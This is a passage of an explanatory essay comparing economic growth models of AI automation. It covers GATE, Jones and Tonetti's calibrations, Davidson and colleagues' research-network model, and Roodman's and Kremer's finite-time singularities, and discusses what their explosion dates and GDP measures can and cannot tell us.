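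The omission also determines what happens after full automation. Because digital workers can be accumulated, the economy approaches the AK model, and its growth rate levels off instead of accelerating forever. Computing power and software efficiency both have ceilings, so the number of digital workers eventually stops rising. With A constant and land fixed, growth in the model then ends. GATE's long-run behavior is not evidence against an explosion, because Epoch AI ruled one out when it built the model.

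During the transition, *GATE*'s default settings still give growth of roughly 6 to 60 percent a year, or 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3 percent. Most of the acceleration happens over about a decade. Investment in computing may exceed 10 percent of world output, around 50 times its level when Epoch AI released the model in March 2025. Even with cautious assumptions about research, the economy builds up enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. This result depends on the assumption that AI can learn any task given enough compute.

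The planner immediately devotes 20 percent of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, to AI, so this is far from a forecast. Epoch AI calls the spending unrealistic and links it to the assumption that AI can replace people at every task without robots or other equipment.

In the guide to the interactive version, Epoch AI writes that the results are not its own forecasts and that the numbers are much less reliable than the general patterns. It also warns that the program sometimes fails to find the planner's best choice, so users who get a strange result can change the settings slightly and see whether it persists.

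### Golub's review

Epoch AI sought outside comments and received extensive reviews from Ben Golub and Ryan Greenblatt. In his review, which Epoch AI has posted, Golub, an economist, recommends publication and expects the treatment of technology to become a benchmark. He particularly likes that better software improves all chips while better hardware improves only new ones. He knew of no earlier model that did this, but Davidson's model already made the same distinction.

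Golub's most important criticism is that ρ is the same for all tasks and never changes. AI might at first do routine work that makes experienced professionals more productive, and later supervise or replace them. The elasticity would then change during the period the model describes. Golub suspects that many of the qualitative results might not hold if it did. If he is right, Epoch AI's advice to trust the patterns more than the numbers is less reassuring than it seems.

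Golub also objects to describing AI as accumulated labor, though this doesn't affect the equations. A digital worker exists only while a program is running, and what people accumulate is algorithms and chips. His more practical complaint is that the tradeoff between training and running AI needs a better explanation. In the model, a larger training run reduces the computation needed to perform hard tasks, yet companies usually charge more per unit of text for their largest models. Golub guesses that larger models solve problems more directly and need less text, but he wants the paper to explain this.

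Golub would like to see the effects of taxes and subsidies on investment. An optional setting in Epoch AI's model assumes that companies do too little research because others share the benefits. Golub points out that others also share the dangers, such as biological hazards and political instability, so companies may be doing too much.

### What the two models keep and what they leave out

| | Davidson's model | GATE |
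|---|---|---|
| Shared with Zeira | Machines replace people task by task | The same |
| Shared with Acemoglu and Restrepo | A threshold that moves along a line of tasks | The same |
| Shared with Aghion, Jones and Jones | Tasks as complements, in both production and research | Tasks as complements, in production only |
| Added | Training and runtime requirements for each task, a stock of chips | A planner, costs of rapid expansion, a tradeoff between training and runtime, physical limits |
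| Left out | New tasks, prices, physical labor, AI's effect on general research | New tasks, prices and wages, research tasks, general productivity growth |

In both models the list of tasks is fixed. Davidson treats new work as a new use of existing tasks. When AI makes some tasks cheap, the others become more important, and he argues that this shift can represent the appearance of new tasks that AI can't do yet. This accounts for how much human labor the economy needs, but in his model AI eventually learns the other tasks too. Neither model has an equivalent of Acemoglu and Restrepo's mechanism, in which cheap labor encourages inventors to create work for people. Golub gives taking part in trials of AI-developed drugs as one example of new work.

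The model's tasks also differ only in the compute they require. Epoch AI acknowledges that the distinction between cognitive and manual work probably matters a great deal, since AI has made slower progress in the physical world, but it had no good data on what physical tasks are worth or what robots can do. It raises a similar doubt about effective compute, a single number that doesn't distinguish algorithms that reduce the compute needed for existing abilities from those that create new ones. Delays in moving data between chips could also severely limit training runs beyond about 10²⁸ to 10³¹ operations, however many chips a developer owns.

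Leaving out prices is easiest to defend when AI is far cheaper than people. Davidson calculates that computing power equal to a human brain, at 10¹⁵ operations per second, already cost about $10 an hour. But his central estimate of the computing power needed for the hardest tasks is 100 times higher, which would cost $1,000 an hour at the same price. At the rates of progress in the simulated year, that cost would take eight or nine years to fall to $10. He assumes that AI has a roughly 60-fold one-time advantage in research, which would cover most of the difference there. In the rest of the economy, AI could be capable of a task for years before it was worth using. For this reason, a technical note from Coefficient Giving keeps Zeira's cost comparison and tracks when a machine becomes cheaper than a person at each task.

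## Two calibrations of 2026 that time the explosion differently

The simulation at the end of Jones and Tonetti's study of past automation also relies on Zeira's cost comparison. If machines keep taking over work as they have since 1950, growth in their model reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) start from similar ideas but get a singularity within six years when machines do all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors.

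### Output pays for research, and research improves machines

Jones and Tonetti's model has a single stock of ideas, A. People spend a constant fraction of output on research, so the idea production function is the one used earlier for an economy with fixed land:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \kappa Y^{\lambda} A^{\phi}$$

More ideas make both machines and people more productive at their tasks:

$$\psi_{K,i} = A^{\eta_K} f(i), \qquad \psi_L = A^{\eta_L}$$

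When A rises by 1 percent, machines improve by η_K percent and people by η_L percent, and η_K is much larger. The function f(i) describes how well machines suit task i. It is highest for the easiest task and falls toward zero for the hardest ones. Firms give a task to machines once machines can do it more cheaply than people, so they automate the easiest tasks first.

Jones and Tonetti call the result a flywheel. Automation raises output, which funds more research. That research improves the machines, which then take over more tasks. In this model, research uses the same goods as everything else, so a single process automates both, and machines can't take over research sooner than the rest of the economy.

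The shape of f determines how hard the remaining tasks are to automate. Near the last task, f(i) is roughly (1−i)^3.93. Going from 80 to 90 percent automation therefore requires machines' cost advantage at any given task to grow about 15-fold, and so does going from 90 to 95 percent. At the recent pace, each step would take 40 to 50 years.

### Three guesses about the last tasks

Jones and Tonetti fit f to the capital share and the automated share of tasks at four dates between 1950 and 2023. These data provide little information about the tasks that machines would take over last, so they try three assumptions about those tasks.

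| Assumption | Capital share in the long run | Growth in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Machines eventually do every task | 100% | Explodes |
| People's share shrinks toward zero but never reaches it | About 36% | Depends on the strength of the feedback |
| People keep 3% of tasks forever | 0% | Falls to 0.5% a year |

The 0.5 percent in the last row is the rate at which people get better at their tasks. Once machines are almost infinitely productive at everything else, output can't grow faster than that. Jones and Tonetti give running a kindergarten classroom and rewiring a renovated building as examples of work that people may keep for at least several decades.

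The equations for the three cases differ only by a constant of about one millionth, which is added to f, subtracted from it or left out. At the easiest task, f itself is about 0.2. No record of past automation could reveal such a small difference, yet it determines whether income becomes infinite or almost stops growing. In the slower of the two calibrations, the three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

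### Continuing the past, or computers everywhere

Both calibrations use a σ of 0.3, a λ of 1 and a φ of −2. In both, the population grows by 1 percent a year, people invest 20 percent of output, and 5 percent of capital wears out each year. The important difference is how much faster machines improve than people.

- **AI as a continuation of the past.** Machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, the estimate for American private business since 1950. Income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be if growth stayed constant.
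- **AI as a break with the past.** Machines everywhere improve 9.5 points faster than people, as in the computer industry. Growth exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and reaches 9.6 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people keep some essential tasks forever.

The second calibration begins in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent a year, but American output per hour grew by only 2.1 percent a year between late 2019 and mid-2026. If AI does break with past trends, the acceleration would begin later than in the simulation, and the explosion would presumably come later too. Jones and Tonetti regard the two calibrations as extremes and expect a mix of both.

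The numbers have also changed between drafts, slightly in the slow calibration and considerably in the fast one. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti's slow calibration put output 4 percent above trend by 2040 and 19 percent above by 2060. The March draft lowered the 2060 figure to 13 percent, and Jones raised it to 15 in slides from May. For the fast calibration, the slides show growth of 13.0 percent at the point where the March chart shows 9.6. The blog Bayesian Investor dates the 13.0 percent to 2040 and reports that σ is now 0.2.

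### The feedback parameter Φ

Whether growth explodes in the middle case, where people's share of tasks shrinks toward zero, depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ:

$$\Phi = \frac{\lambda}{1-\phi}\left(\eta_L + \frac{s_K}{1-s_K}\,\eta_K\right)$$

Here s_K is the long-run capital share, and Φ is the further growth in output that a 1 percent rise in output produces after one trip around the flywheel.

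| | Like private business | Like computers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% more output raises ideas by | 0.33% | 0.33% |
| 1% more ideas improves machines by | 4.1% | 10.0% |
| 1% more ideas raises output per person by | 2.9% | 6.2% |
| Φ | 0.95 | 2.06 |

If Φ is above one, each trip adds more than the last and growth explodes. If it is below one, growth per person settles at

$$g_y = \frac{\Phi\, n}{1-\Phi}$$

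where n is population growth. With Φ at 0.95 and n at 1 percent, this gives 19 percent a year. That is far above anything in economic history, but the economy approaches it so slowly that growth is still 2.5 percent in 2075. With a Φ of 0.9 the long-run rate would be 9 percent, and with 0.8 it would be 4 percent. If the population stopped growing, growth would eventually fade to zero at any Φ below one.

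A Φ of 0.95 is too close to one to tell which side of it the economy is on. The feedback was strong enough for an explosion in the January draft but not in the March draft. The March draft also contains a small error that would reverse its result. It lists the exponent in f as 3.46 and another parameter as 3.93, but only an exponent of 3.93 reproduces the capital share of 36 percent and the Φ of 0.95, so the two numbers were almost certainly swapped. With an exponent of 3.46, the long-run capital share would be 41 percent, Φ would be 1.13, and growth would explode.

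None of this affects the next few decades much, because Φ describes where the economy is heading but gives little indication of how soon it will get there.

### Why a Φ of two still means decades

To explain the wait, Jones and Tonetti use the equation that gave the date of a singularity earlier, with Φ−1 in place of φ. Its solution reaches infinity after

$$t^* = \frac{1}{(\Phi-1)\,g}$$

years, where g is the growth rate at the start. The table applies the formula to different starting rates.

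| Growth at the start | Φ = 1.1 | Φ = 1.5 | Φ = 2.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 500 years | 100 years | 47 years |
| 4.2% a year | 238 years | 48 years | 22 years |
| 70% a year | 14 years | 3 years | 1.3 years |

An economy growing by 4 percent a year doubles slowly, so the early doublings take up most of the time before the explosion. In the full simulation of the computer calibration, the explosion takes about 40 years instead of 22. Jones and Tonetti attribute the slow pace to weak links, since people still do some essential tasks for most of that time.

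The last row corresponds to a quantity that doubles every year. World output has never grown that fast, but the computing power available for AI has come close. In Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, the effective compute for running AI roughly doubles in a year. An explosion that begins in AI research therefore has a much shorter way to go than one that begins in the whole economy.

### Research fields that speed each other up

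Davidson and Korinek wrote the other paper with Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden. Their model replaces the single stock of ideas with a network of research sectors, in which progress in one makes research in others more productive. Better software, for example, helps engineers design chips, and better chips run more software.

They distinguish two feedback loops. The technological loop runs directly from one research sector to another. In the economic loop, better technology raises output, and the higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas, even if neither is strong enough alone.

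A simple example with three fields shows how the loops add up. Suppose AI does a share b of the research tasks in each field, and σ = 1. The amount of AI research depends on effective compute, which is software efficiency times chip performance per dollar times spending on chips. Spending is a constant share of output. For each field, let r = λ/(1−φ), the percentage by which its technology eventually improves if research input rises by 1 percent.

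Now let effective compute rise by 1 percent. Software then improves by r·b percent and so do chips, each with its own r and b, and both gains add directly to effective compute. General technology improves in the same way, but it has to work through output, where the capital multiplier 1/(1−α) enlarges the gain. Growth explodes if the gains add up to more than the original 1 percent:

$$r_{\text{software}}\,b_{\text{software}} + r_{\text{chips}}\,b_{\text{chips}} + \frac{r_{\text{general}}\,b_{\text{general}}}{1-\alpha} > 1$$

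The first two terms are the technological loop and the last is the economic loop. With only general research, the condition reduces to the one Aghion and colleagues found for partial automation. In a larger network, where every field can affect every other, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these effects would have to exceed one.

The table uses estimates from earlier work. For software, r is 0.83, the lowest value Tadepalli lists, so software can't explode by itself. For chips it is 5.2, from Davidson's 2023 model, and for general technology it is one third. The capital share is also one third, and machines do all software research.

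| Share of other research that AI does | Software | Chips | General technology | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.83 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 |
| 1% | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| 5% | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 1.12 |
| 10% | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 1.40 |

In this example, automating about 3 percent of other research is enough. Almost all of the effect comes from chips, where past returns to research have been far higher than in the economy as a whole. If chip designers are running out of improvements, the r of 5.2 is too high for the future, and automating a small share of research outside software matters much less.

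The six-year result comes from what Davidson and colleagues call a simple simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress. They assume that software research is already automated, so the six years don't include the time before that.

### Bottlenecks in the network

With σ at one, automating a small share of tasks keeps yielding gains as AI improves. If AI does 5 percent of the tasks in chip research, a thousandfold increase in its work raises research input by 41 percent, and another thousandfold increase raises it by a further 41 percent. With σ at 0.5, even unlimited AI work on the same 5 percent raises research input by only 11 percent, because people still have to do the other 95 percent.

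If tasks are complements, the 5 percent therefore can't stay fixed. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn their result as long as AI takes over tasks fast enough. Tadepalli's condition on automation gives an idea of how fast. With σ at 0.5 and plenty of computing power, each 1 percent improvement in chips would have to reduce people's share of chip research by only 0.1 percent. For general technology, which has a much lower r, the required reduction would be 1.5 percent.

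This is a good answer to the claim that weak links make an explosion impossible, but a weaker answer to the claim that they delay it, because Jones and Tonetti dispute how quickly AI will take over the remaining tasks. Computing power for experiments could also be a bottleneck, and Whitfill and Wu's data were inconclusive about that.

### Where the gap comes from

| | Jones and Tonetti's model | The network model |
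|---|---|---|
| Research | One stock of ideas for the whole economy | Several sectors that improve each other |
| Automation | Follows from the costs of machines and people | Full in software research, 5% elsewhere |
| Pace at the start | Output per person grows by 2.0% or 4.2% a year | Trends in AI progress |
| Start of the clock | 2020 | Once this automation is in place |
| Explosion | Before 2060 if all machines improve like computers | Within six years |

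The initial growth rate probably explains more of the gap in timing than anything else in the equations. If research in Jones and Tonetti's slow calibration had software's r of 0.83 instead of one third, Φ would rise from 0.95 to about 2.4. By their rough formula, an economy growing at 2 percent a year would still take about 36 years to explode, while something that doubles every year would take about one year with the same Φ.

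Whether there is an explosion at all still depends on returns to research. Jones and Tonetti apply the economy-wide φ of −2 to every kind of research. This is reasonable if AI improves all fields about equally, but it misses a feedback loop that runs mostly through software and chips, where returns have been higher. Their estimate that infinitely productive software would add only about 1 percent to GDP likewise counts only what software contributes to production today, whereas in a network better software also speeds up research.

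Within Jones and Tonetti's own model, the pace of automation matters more than σ. They show that Φ is roughly

$$\Phi \approx \frac{0.5\% + \theta/(1-\sigma)}{3\%}$$

where θ is the share of remaining manual tasks that machines take over each year at the start, 0.5 percent is people's improvement at their tasks, and 3 percent is the growth of total output. The table varies θ and σ and leaves everything else alone.

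| | θ = 0.85% | θ = 1.7% | θ = 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| σ = 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| σ = 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 2.8 |

The middle column uses the automation rate that ChatGPT's Deep Research tool helped estimate for private business. If the true rate is half as high, none of these values of σ leads to an explosion. If the estimate is right and σ is 0.5, growth explodes, though slowly, even if AI just continues past patterns.

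The two models also have different purposes. In Jones and Tonetti's, automation depends on wages and the quality of machines, so they can ask when machines will take over the remaining work. Davidson and colleagues ask what happens after machines have taken over one important part of it. Someone who expects AI to automate software research by 2030 could accept the six years without rejecting Jones and Tonetti's evidence on the past. The remaining disagreement would be over whether software research can get far ahead of the rest of the economy, which Jones and Tonetti's model rules out by assuming a single automation process.

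### Objections from both sides

Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, more than twice the rate in the latest version of Jones and Tonetti's fast calibration. The post mainly argues that σ no longer matters once people aren't the weak links, and that general-purpose robots will bring that about around 2030. Energy and similar inputs would then limit growth.

The argument is right about human labor in the model, though σ would still matter for energy, as it did for land. The date is much less certain, because it depends on AI's rapid progress on mostly cognitive benchmarks carrying over to physical work, and on ordinary engineering removing the remaining limits of robot hardware. The post also attributes Jones's slow growth almost entirely to σ, but the two calibrations in the March draft contradict this, since both use a σ of 0.3 and only one explodes by 2060.

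Coey was responding to the January draft, which projected a 4 percent gain by 2040 and an explosion that might become detectable only after 2100. His complaint that economists calibrate to past decades applies fully to the slow calibration but less to the one based on computers, which assumes that machines everywhere improve at a rate only one industry has achieved. Coey also expects researchers to concentrate on the tasks that hold output back, which even that scenario doesn't account for.

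Jones's example of a slow transition is the self-driving car. People still do most of the driving, more than twenty years after a 2005 driverless race organized by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Conversable Economist, a blog by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay on AI, adds land, natural resources and slow organizational and political change to the list of weak links. Neither paper's headline result depends on a fixed supply of land. If land or energy became scarce, both explosion dates would be too early.

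Jones and Tonetti include an earlier manuscript by Davidson and his co-authors among works that "highlight theoretical possibilities", in contrast to their own use of industry data. The contrast is fair on automation, because a calibration to AI progress can show how strong the feedback would be after full automation, but not that full automation is near. However, seventy years of data on private business contain almost no information about AI systems that improve themselves.

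### Is the loop strong enough yet?

A more direct test is whether AI already speeds up AI research enough for progress to feed on itself. In Cunningham and colleagues' figures, each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises productivity by about 9 percent, but this feedback loop requires 15 percent or more. The figures imply that the loop has at most 60 percent of the strength it needs. Two of the paper's nine authors explain in *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a note from METR, which measures what AI systems can do, that they study the loop to find out whether to expect capabilities to grow faster than they have over the past five years.

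The estimate doesn't conflict with the six-year simulation, because people still do part of the software research. In the example with three fields, if AI does 5 percent of other research, growth explodes only once AI does about 86 percent of software research. If the r for software is 1.25, as in Davidson's 2023 model, 57 percent is enough. A loop that is too weak today could therefore become strong enough well before full automation, and the productivity gain per point seems to be rising. But the 9 percent is a rough estimate for a short period, and it measures progress in AI capabilities. Even if the gain passed 15 percent, the economic loop would need time to turn better AI into higher output.

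## What a finite-time singularity in a growth model means

Davidson and colleagues' simulation and the faster of Jones and Tonetti's two calibrations both reach infinite output at a finite date, because growth in their equations speeds up so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite number of years. No real economy can produce infinite output, so the equations must stop describing the economy before that date. We can't determine from the equations how long before that date they stop being accurate, or what happens afterwards.

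### A singularity in year 67

Suppose output grows by 3 percent a year, and the growth rate g itself grows at the rate g/2. In the first year, g then rises by 1.5 percent of its own value, from 3 percent to about 3.05. As an equation, with t for the years since the start, this is

$$\frac{dg}{dt} = g\cdot\frac{g}{2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad g = \frac{2}{66.7 - t}$$

Growth doubles to 6 percent after 33 years and to 12 percent after another 17. It reaches 30 percent in year 60 and 300 percent in year 66, and the denominator reaches zero in year 67. The solution ends at this singularity, so the matching formula for output is meaningless for later years. For year 70, it gives output that is 400 times the starting level and falling.

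Now suppose that output can't exceed 1,000 times its starting level, and that growth slows as the economy gets closer to this limit. (The example multiplies the growth rate by the fraction of the limit that is still unused.)

| Year | Growth, no limit | Output, no limit | Growth with the limit | Output with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1 | 3% | 1 |
| 30 | 5.5% | 3.3 | 5.4% | 3.3 |
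| 50 | 12% | 16 | 12% | 16 |
| 60 | 30% | 100 | 25% | 85 |
| 65 | 120% | 1,600 | 36% | 424 |
| 66 | 300% | 10,000 | 30% | 590 |
| 70 | – | – | 2% | 979 |

For the first 50 years, the limit makes almost no difference. After that, it turns the divergence into a surge that levels off. Growth peaks at 37 percent in year 64 and is down to 2 percent by year 70. The peak is higher when the limit is higher. It would be 12 percent with a limit of 100 times the starting level and 115 percent with a limit of 10,000 times.

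The impossibility of infinite output is therefore weaker evidence against the equation than it seems. Under the equation, output passes 1,000 times its starting level only about two years before the singularity, when growth is already above 90 percent a year. A limit on output at that level proves only that the equation fails by then. The equation can also fail much earlier, for reasons unrelated to such limits.

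### The population curve that pointed to 2026

The best-known singularity of this kind is in a curve for world population. The cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published it in *Science* in 1960. On this curve, population roughly doubles whenever the time left until a certain date halves. According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, they fitted the curve to 24 population estimates for the years 0 to 1958. The fit put the date in 2026, and they chose Friday, November 13.

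The table compares the curve with population figures from Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*.

| Decade | Yearly growth on the curve | Actual yearly growth | Population at the end, on the curve | Actual population at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 1.6% | 2.0% | 3.3 billion | 3.7 billion |
| 1970s | 1.9% | 1.9% | 4.0 billion | 4.5 billion |
| 1980s | 2.4% | 1.8% | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |

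*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) reports that the population growth rate peaked at 2.1 percent in 1968 and had fallen by half by 2020. Yet population stayed above the curve for decades. Stuart Umpleby published a piece in *Science* in 1987 called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms reports that population was still ahead in 1994. The blog post *End of the world in 2026?* estimates that it fell behind only around 2000. The curve passed 100 billion people at the start of 2025, when the actual population was a little over 8 billion.

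Population size was a poor warning sign because it reflects all past growth, including the fast growth of the 1960s. The problem would have been visible in the growth rate about twenty years earlier.

### Why population growth sped up and then slowed

Von Foerster and his colleagues were electrical engineers and, as Kremer points out, didn't build an explicit economic model. Kremer built one on two assumptions. The first is that an invention costs the same however many people use it, so if everyone has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people improve technology twice as fast. The second is that for most of history, better technology led to more people instead of richer ones, because population grew until income fell back to its old level.

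Let P be population, c a constant and f land's share of output. If income per person stays the same, population grows 1/f times as fast as technology A:

$$\frac{1}{P}\frac{dP}{dt} = \frac{1}{f}\cdot\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \frac{c}{f}\,P$$

With a land share of one third, a 1 percent improvement in technology feeds 3 percent more people, who then improve technology 3 percent faster. The population growth rate is therefore proportional to population, which gives the equation a singularity. Kremer's data fit this well for most of history, with each additional billion people associated with about half a percentage point more growth a year. He also found that among regions without contact, those with more people initially had faster technological progress. This regional comparison supports the mechanism better than the fit to population history does, since many different equations could fit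 a single accelerating series.

Kremer's fuller model also explains why population growth slowed even as technology kept improving. Families can have only so many children, so once technology improved fast enough, it outpaced population growth and income per person rose. At low incomes, extra income leads to more surviving children, but at high incomes people choose to have fewer.

*End of the world in 2026?* instead attributes the curve's failure to its neglect of finite resources. This explanation fits the facts less well, because a shortage of resources should have made people poorer, but they became richer. Kremer already knew about the slowdown when he wrote, so his model explains it but didn't predict it. In his account, the feedback loop broke when higher output stopped leading to more people. At that point, growth was only about 2 percent a year, and the supposed singularity was almost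 60 years away.

### What random shocks change

David Roodman, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, wondered whether plagues, wars and other accidents might make a singularity avoidable. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020), he models world output since 10,000 BCE as a random process in which growth tends to rise with the size of the economy. He estimates that the growth rate rises with output to the power of 0.55, compared with 0.5 in the year-67 example.

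The timing in his simulations depends heavily on chance. One of twenty simulated histories explodes by 3000 BCE, while others haven't exploded by 5000 CE. But when the simulations start from actual output in 2019, the chance of never exploding is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. He estimates the median date at 2047, with a 95 percent confidence range of 16 years either way.

That range shows only how precisely the data determine the median. It doesn't account for how far random events could move the actual date away from the median, or for the possibility that the equation is wrong. Even if the equation is right, the estimated date depends on which data are used to fit it.

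| Data | Median date of the singularity |
|---|---|
| World output, 10,000 BCE to 2019 | 2047 |
| The same, but ending in 2000 | 2031 |
| A different set of output estimates, also ending in 2000 | 2022 |
| World output since 1 million BCE | 2041 |
| The same, with yearly instead of ten-yearly data after 1950 | 2060 |
| World population, 10,000 BCE to 2019 | 2175 |

Nineteen more years of data made the predicted date sixteen years later, because the economy grew more slowly than the model predicted. An equation with a power of 0.55 and a singularity in 2047 implies growth of over 6 percent a year in 2019. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, an average of less than 4 percent a year. Starting the same equation from that rate would put the singularity at around 2069.

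Roodman acknowledges that output was unusually high for his model in the nineteenth century and has been unusually low since 1990. He says the slowdown could be a pause, since earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, but sees no way to be sure.

### What the infinity might stand for

One interpretation, from physics, is that singularities are "not present in reality but foreshadow an important transition or change of regime" (Johansen and Sornette 2001, *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*). Their example is a coin spinning to rest on a table. In the idealized equations, its rotation speeds up without limit as it approaches a definite moment. In reality, friction stops it slightly earlier. The equations still correctly predict an abrupt change and roughly when it happens, even though the speed never becomes infinite.

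They put the transition at 2052, give or take ten years, and argue that it has already begun, since population growth peaked around 1970. The analogy is too flexible here, because a slowdown that begins 80 years early looks just like a failed forecast. They accept it as confirmation because 80 years is only 4 percent of the 2,000 years they studied. The coin example works because physicists know what friction does. Without a similar account of what ends the old regime, the model cannot be used to predict the new one.

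A second interpretation is that growth will become very fast but stay finite. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defines explosive growth as at least 30 percent a year and examines whether the world could reach it by 2100. The best argument for this interpretation is that AI could restore a lost link between output and ideas. Higher output used to support a larger population, which produced more ideas, until birth rates fell. If AI can do people's work, higher output can pay for more AI, which has no equivalent of the fall in birth rates as incomes rose. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, a forum post by one of Roodman's colleagues, notes that steady growth since 1880 is to be expected on this view. Models with diminishing returns to research predict steady growth without the link from output to population, and can predict acceleration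 with it.

Some forecasts go much higher than 30 percent. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner, who considers several doublings a year quite possible. A period of growth above 30 percent could be brief. In the year-67 example with a limit, it lasts a little over four years, though output more than quadruples in that time.

Others take the infinity as a sign that the model is wrong. Robert Solow, who won the Nobel prize for his work on growth, joked that it is one thing for a quantity to exceed any bound eventually and another for it to do so "before Christmas". The strongest evidence for this view is that growth since the 1960s has not sped up as the equations required. The infinity itself is a poor reason to reject the equations, because ordinary growth models also stop holding at some point. At a steady 3 percent a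 year, output would be about 7 trillion times larger after a thousand years. Roodman adds that ordinary models produce steady growth only because the modeler assumes that technology or some other input grows at a fixed rate.

He interprets the singularity as a sign that the economy is unstable. When he lets output affect every input, the inputs almost always explode or decay rather than settle into steady growth. In one simulation he added natural resources that production uses up. Output surged as before, then collapsed to almost nothing when the resources ran out. He concludes that another economic explosion, most plausibly through AI, "wouldn't reach infinity, but it could be big", and that a crash is also possible.

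For models of automation, the second interpretation has the strongest case if AI can replace people at every step of the loop. If it can't, the loop is incomplete, and the population curve is the better precedent.

### How GDP could miss an explosion

GDP might not explode even if productive capacity did. The growth rate of real GDP is an average of the growth rates of all goods, weighted by how much people spend on each. *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (Trammell, 2025) gives an example with two goods.

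At first only one good exists, and its output grows by 2 percent a year. Then full automation raises productivity by 30 percent a year for 14 years and makes a new good possible. Each extra unit of the old good is worth less than the last, while every extra unit of the new good is worth the same. People therefore put all their additional capacity into the new good, which ends up with 66/67 of their spending. After that, output of the old good grows by 100 percent a year, but productivity in the new good stops improving.

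| | GDP growth with the new good | GDP growth without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 2% | 2% |
| First 14 years | 30% | 30% |
| Afterwards | 1.5% | 100% |

In the last row, the old good has a weight of only 1/67, so its 100 percent growth adds 1.5 percent to GDP. The new good makes people much better off, yet GDP grows more slowly than it did before automation. If output of the old good followed the year-67 path instead, its 300 percent growth in year 66 would add only 4.5 percent to GDP.

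GDP would still diverge in that case, because the old good's share of spending stays constant. But if there is a limit to how much satisfaction people can get from the old good, its share shrinks toward zero, and GDP growth can fall to zero even while output of the old good diverges. Trammell suspects that such limits exist for today's goods. If new goods keep arriving and each improves slowly at first, GDP growth could then stay slow even though output of every good eventually grows quickly.

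This resembles Baumol's cost disease, but Baumol's slow sector consists of goods that already exist. Here the slow good is new, so automating everything people produce today doesn't prevent the problem. In a comment on the post, Jess Riedel objects that this is still basically Baumol's point, because the result comes from what people want, not from the good being new. He gets a similar slowdown with both goods available from the start. He expects rapid GDP growth as long as some people want things without a natural limit, such as exploring other galaxies. The objection is fair, but it doesn't undermine Trammell's main point that the growth rate of GDP depends on what people want as well as on what the economy can make.

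Trammell thinks sufficiently advanced AI would more likely than not push world growth above 10 percent a year, and he doesn't consider the example a strong reason to expect slow growth. He worries that people use growth forecasts as a proxy for how powerful or dangerous AI will be. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* also quotes, expects growth of 5 percent a year until AI kills everyone. GDP would give no warning in that scenario.

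Measuring output at fixed prices wouldn't solve the problem. Riedel notes that a transistor cost about $1,000 in 1949. At that price, today's transistor output would be worth far more than everything else in the economy. The growth models avoid the issue by combining all tasks into a single good, so an explosion in their output means an explosion in the capacity to make that good.

### Which results to use

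The most useful result is that the growth rate rises over time. In the year-67 example, it rises for more than 60 years with or without the limit. This can be checked early, because growth should reach 4 percent after 17 years and 5 percent after 27. If it has stayed at 3 percent, the economy isn't on that path.

The conditions for an explosion are also useful because they show what to watch. In Kremer's model, the acceleration depended on richer societies having more children. Birth rates showed that this had stopped while population was still above the curve. In models of automation, the corresponding conditions concern how many tasks machines do and how quickly research gets harder.

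The order of events is more reliable than their timing. In the example, growth passes 10 percent about 13 years before it passes 30 percent. In models where the feedback starts in AI research, progress in software and chips should accelerate before the rest of the economy does. If it didn't, the model would be wrong about the mechanism, regardless of the date it predicted.

The date of the singularity can't be used as a forecast because it changes too much with the model's assumptions. If growth starts at 2 percent instead of 3, the singularity moves from year 67 to year 100. If the growth rate rises with output to the power of 0.4 instead of 0.5, it moves to year 83. Both changes are well within the range of disagreement among economists, and neither accounts for the possibility that part of the feedback loop stops working along the way.

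The final level of output is even less informative, because it is the limit that the modeler chose. Raising that limit from 1,000 to 10,000 times the starting level makes the final economy ten times as large but barely changes the first 50 years.
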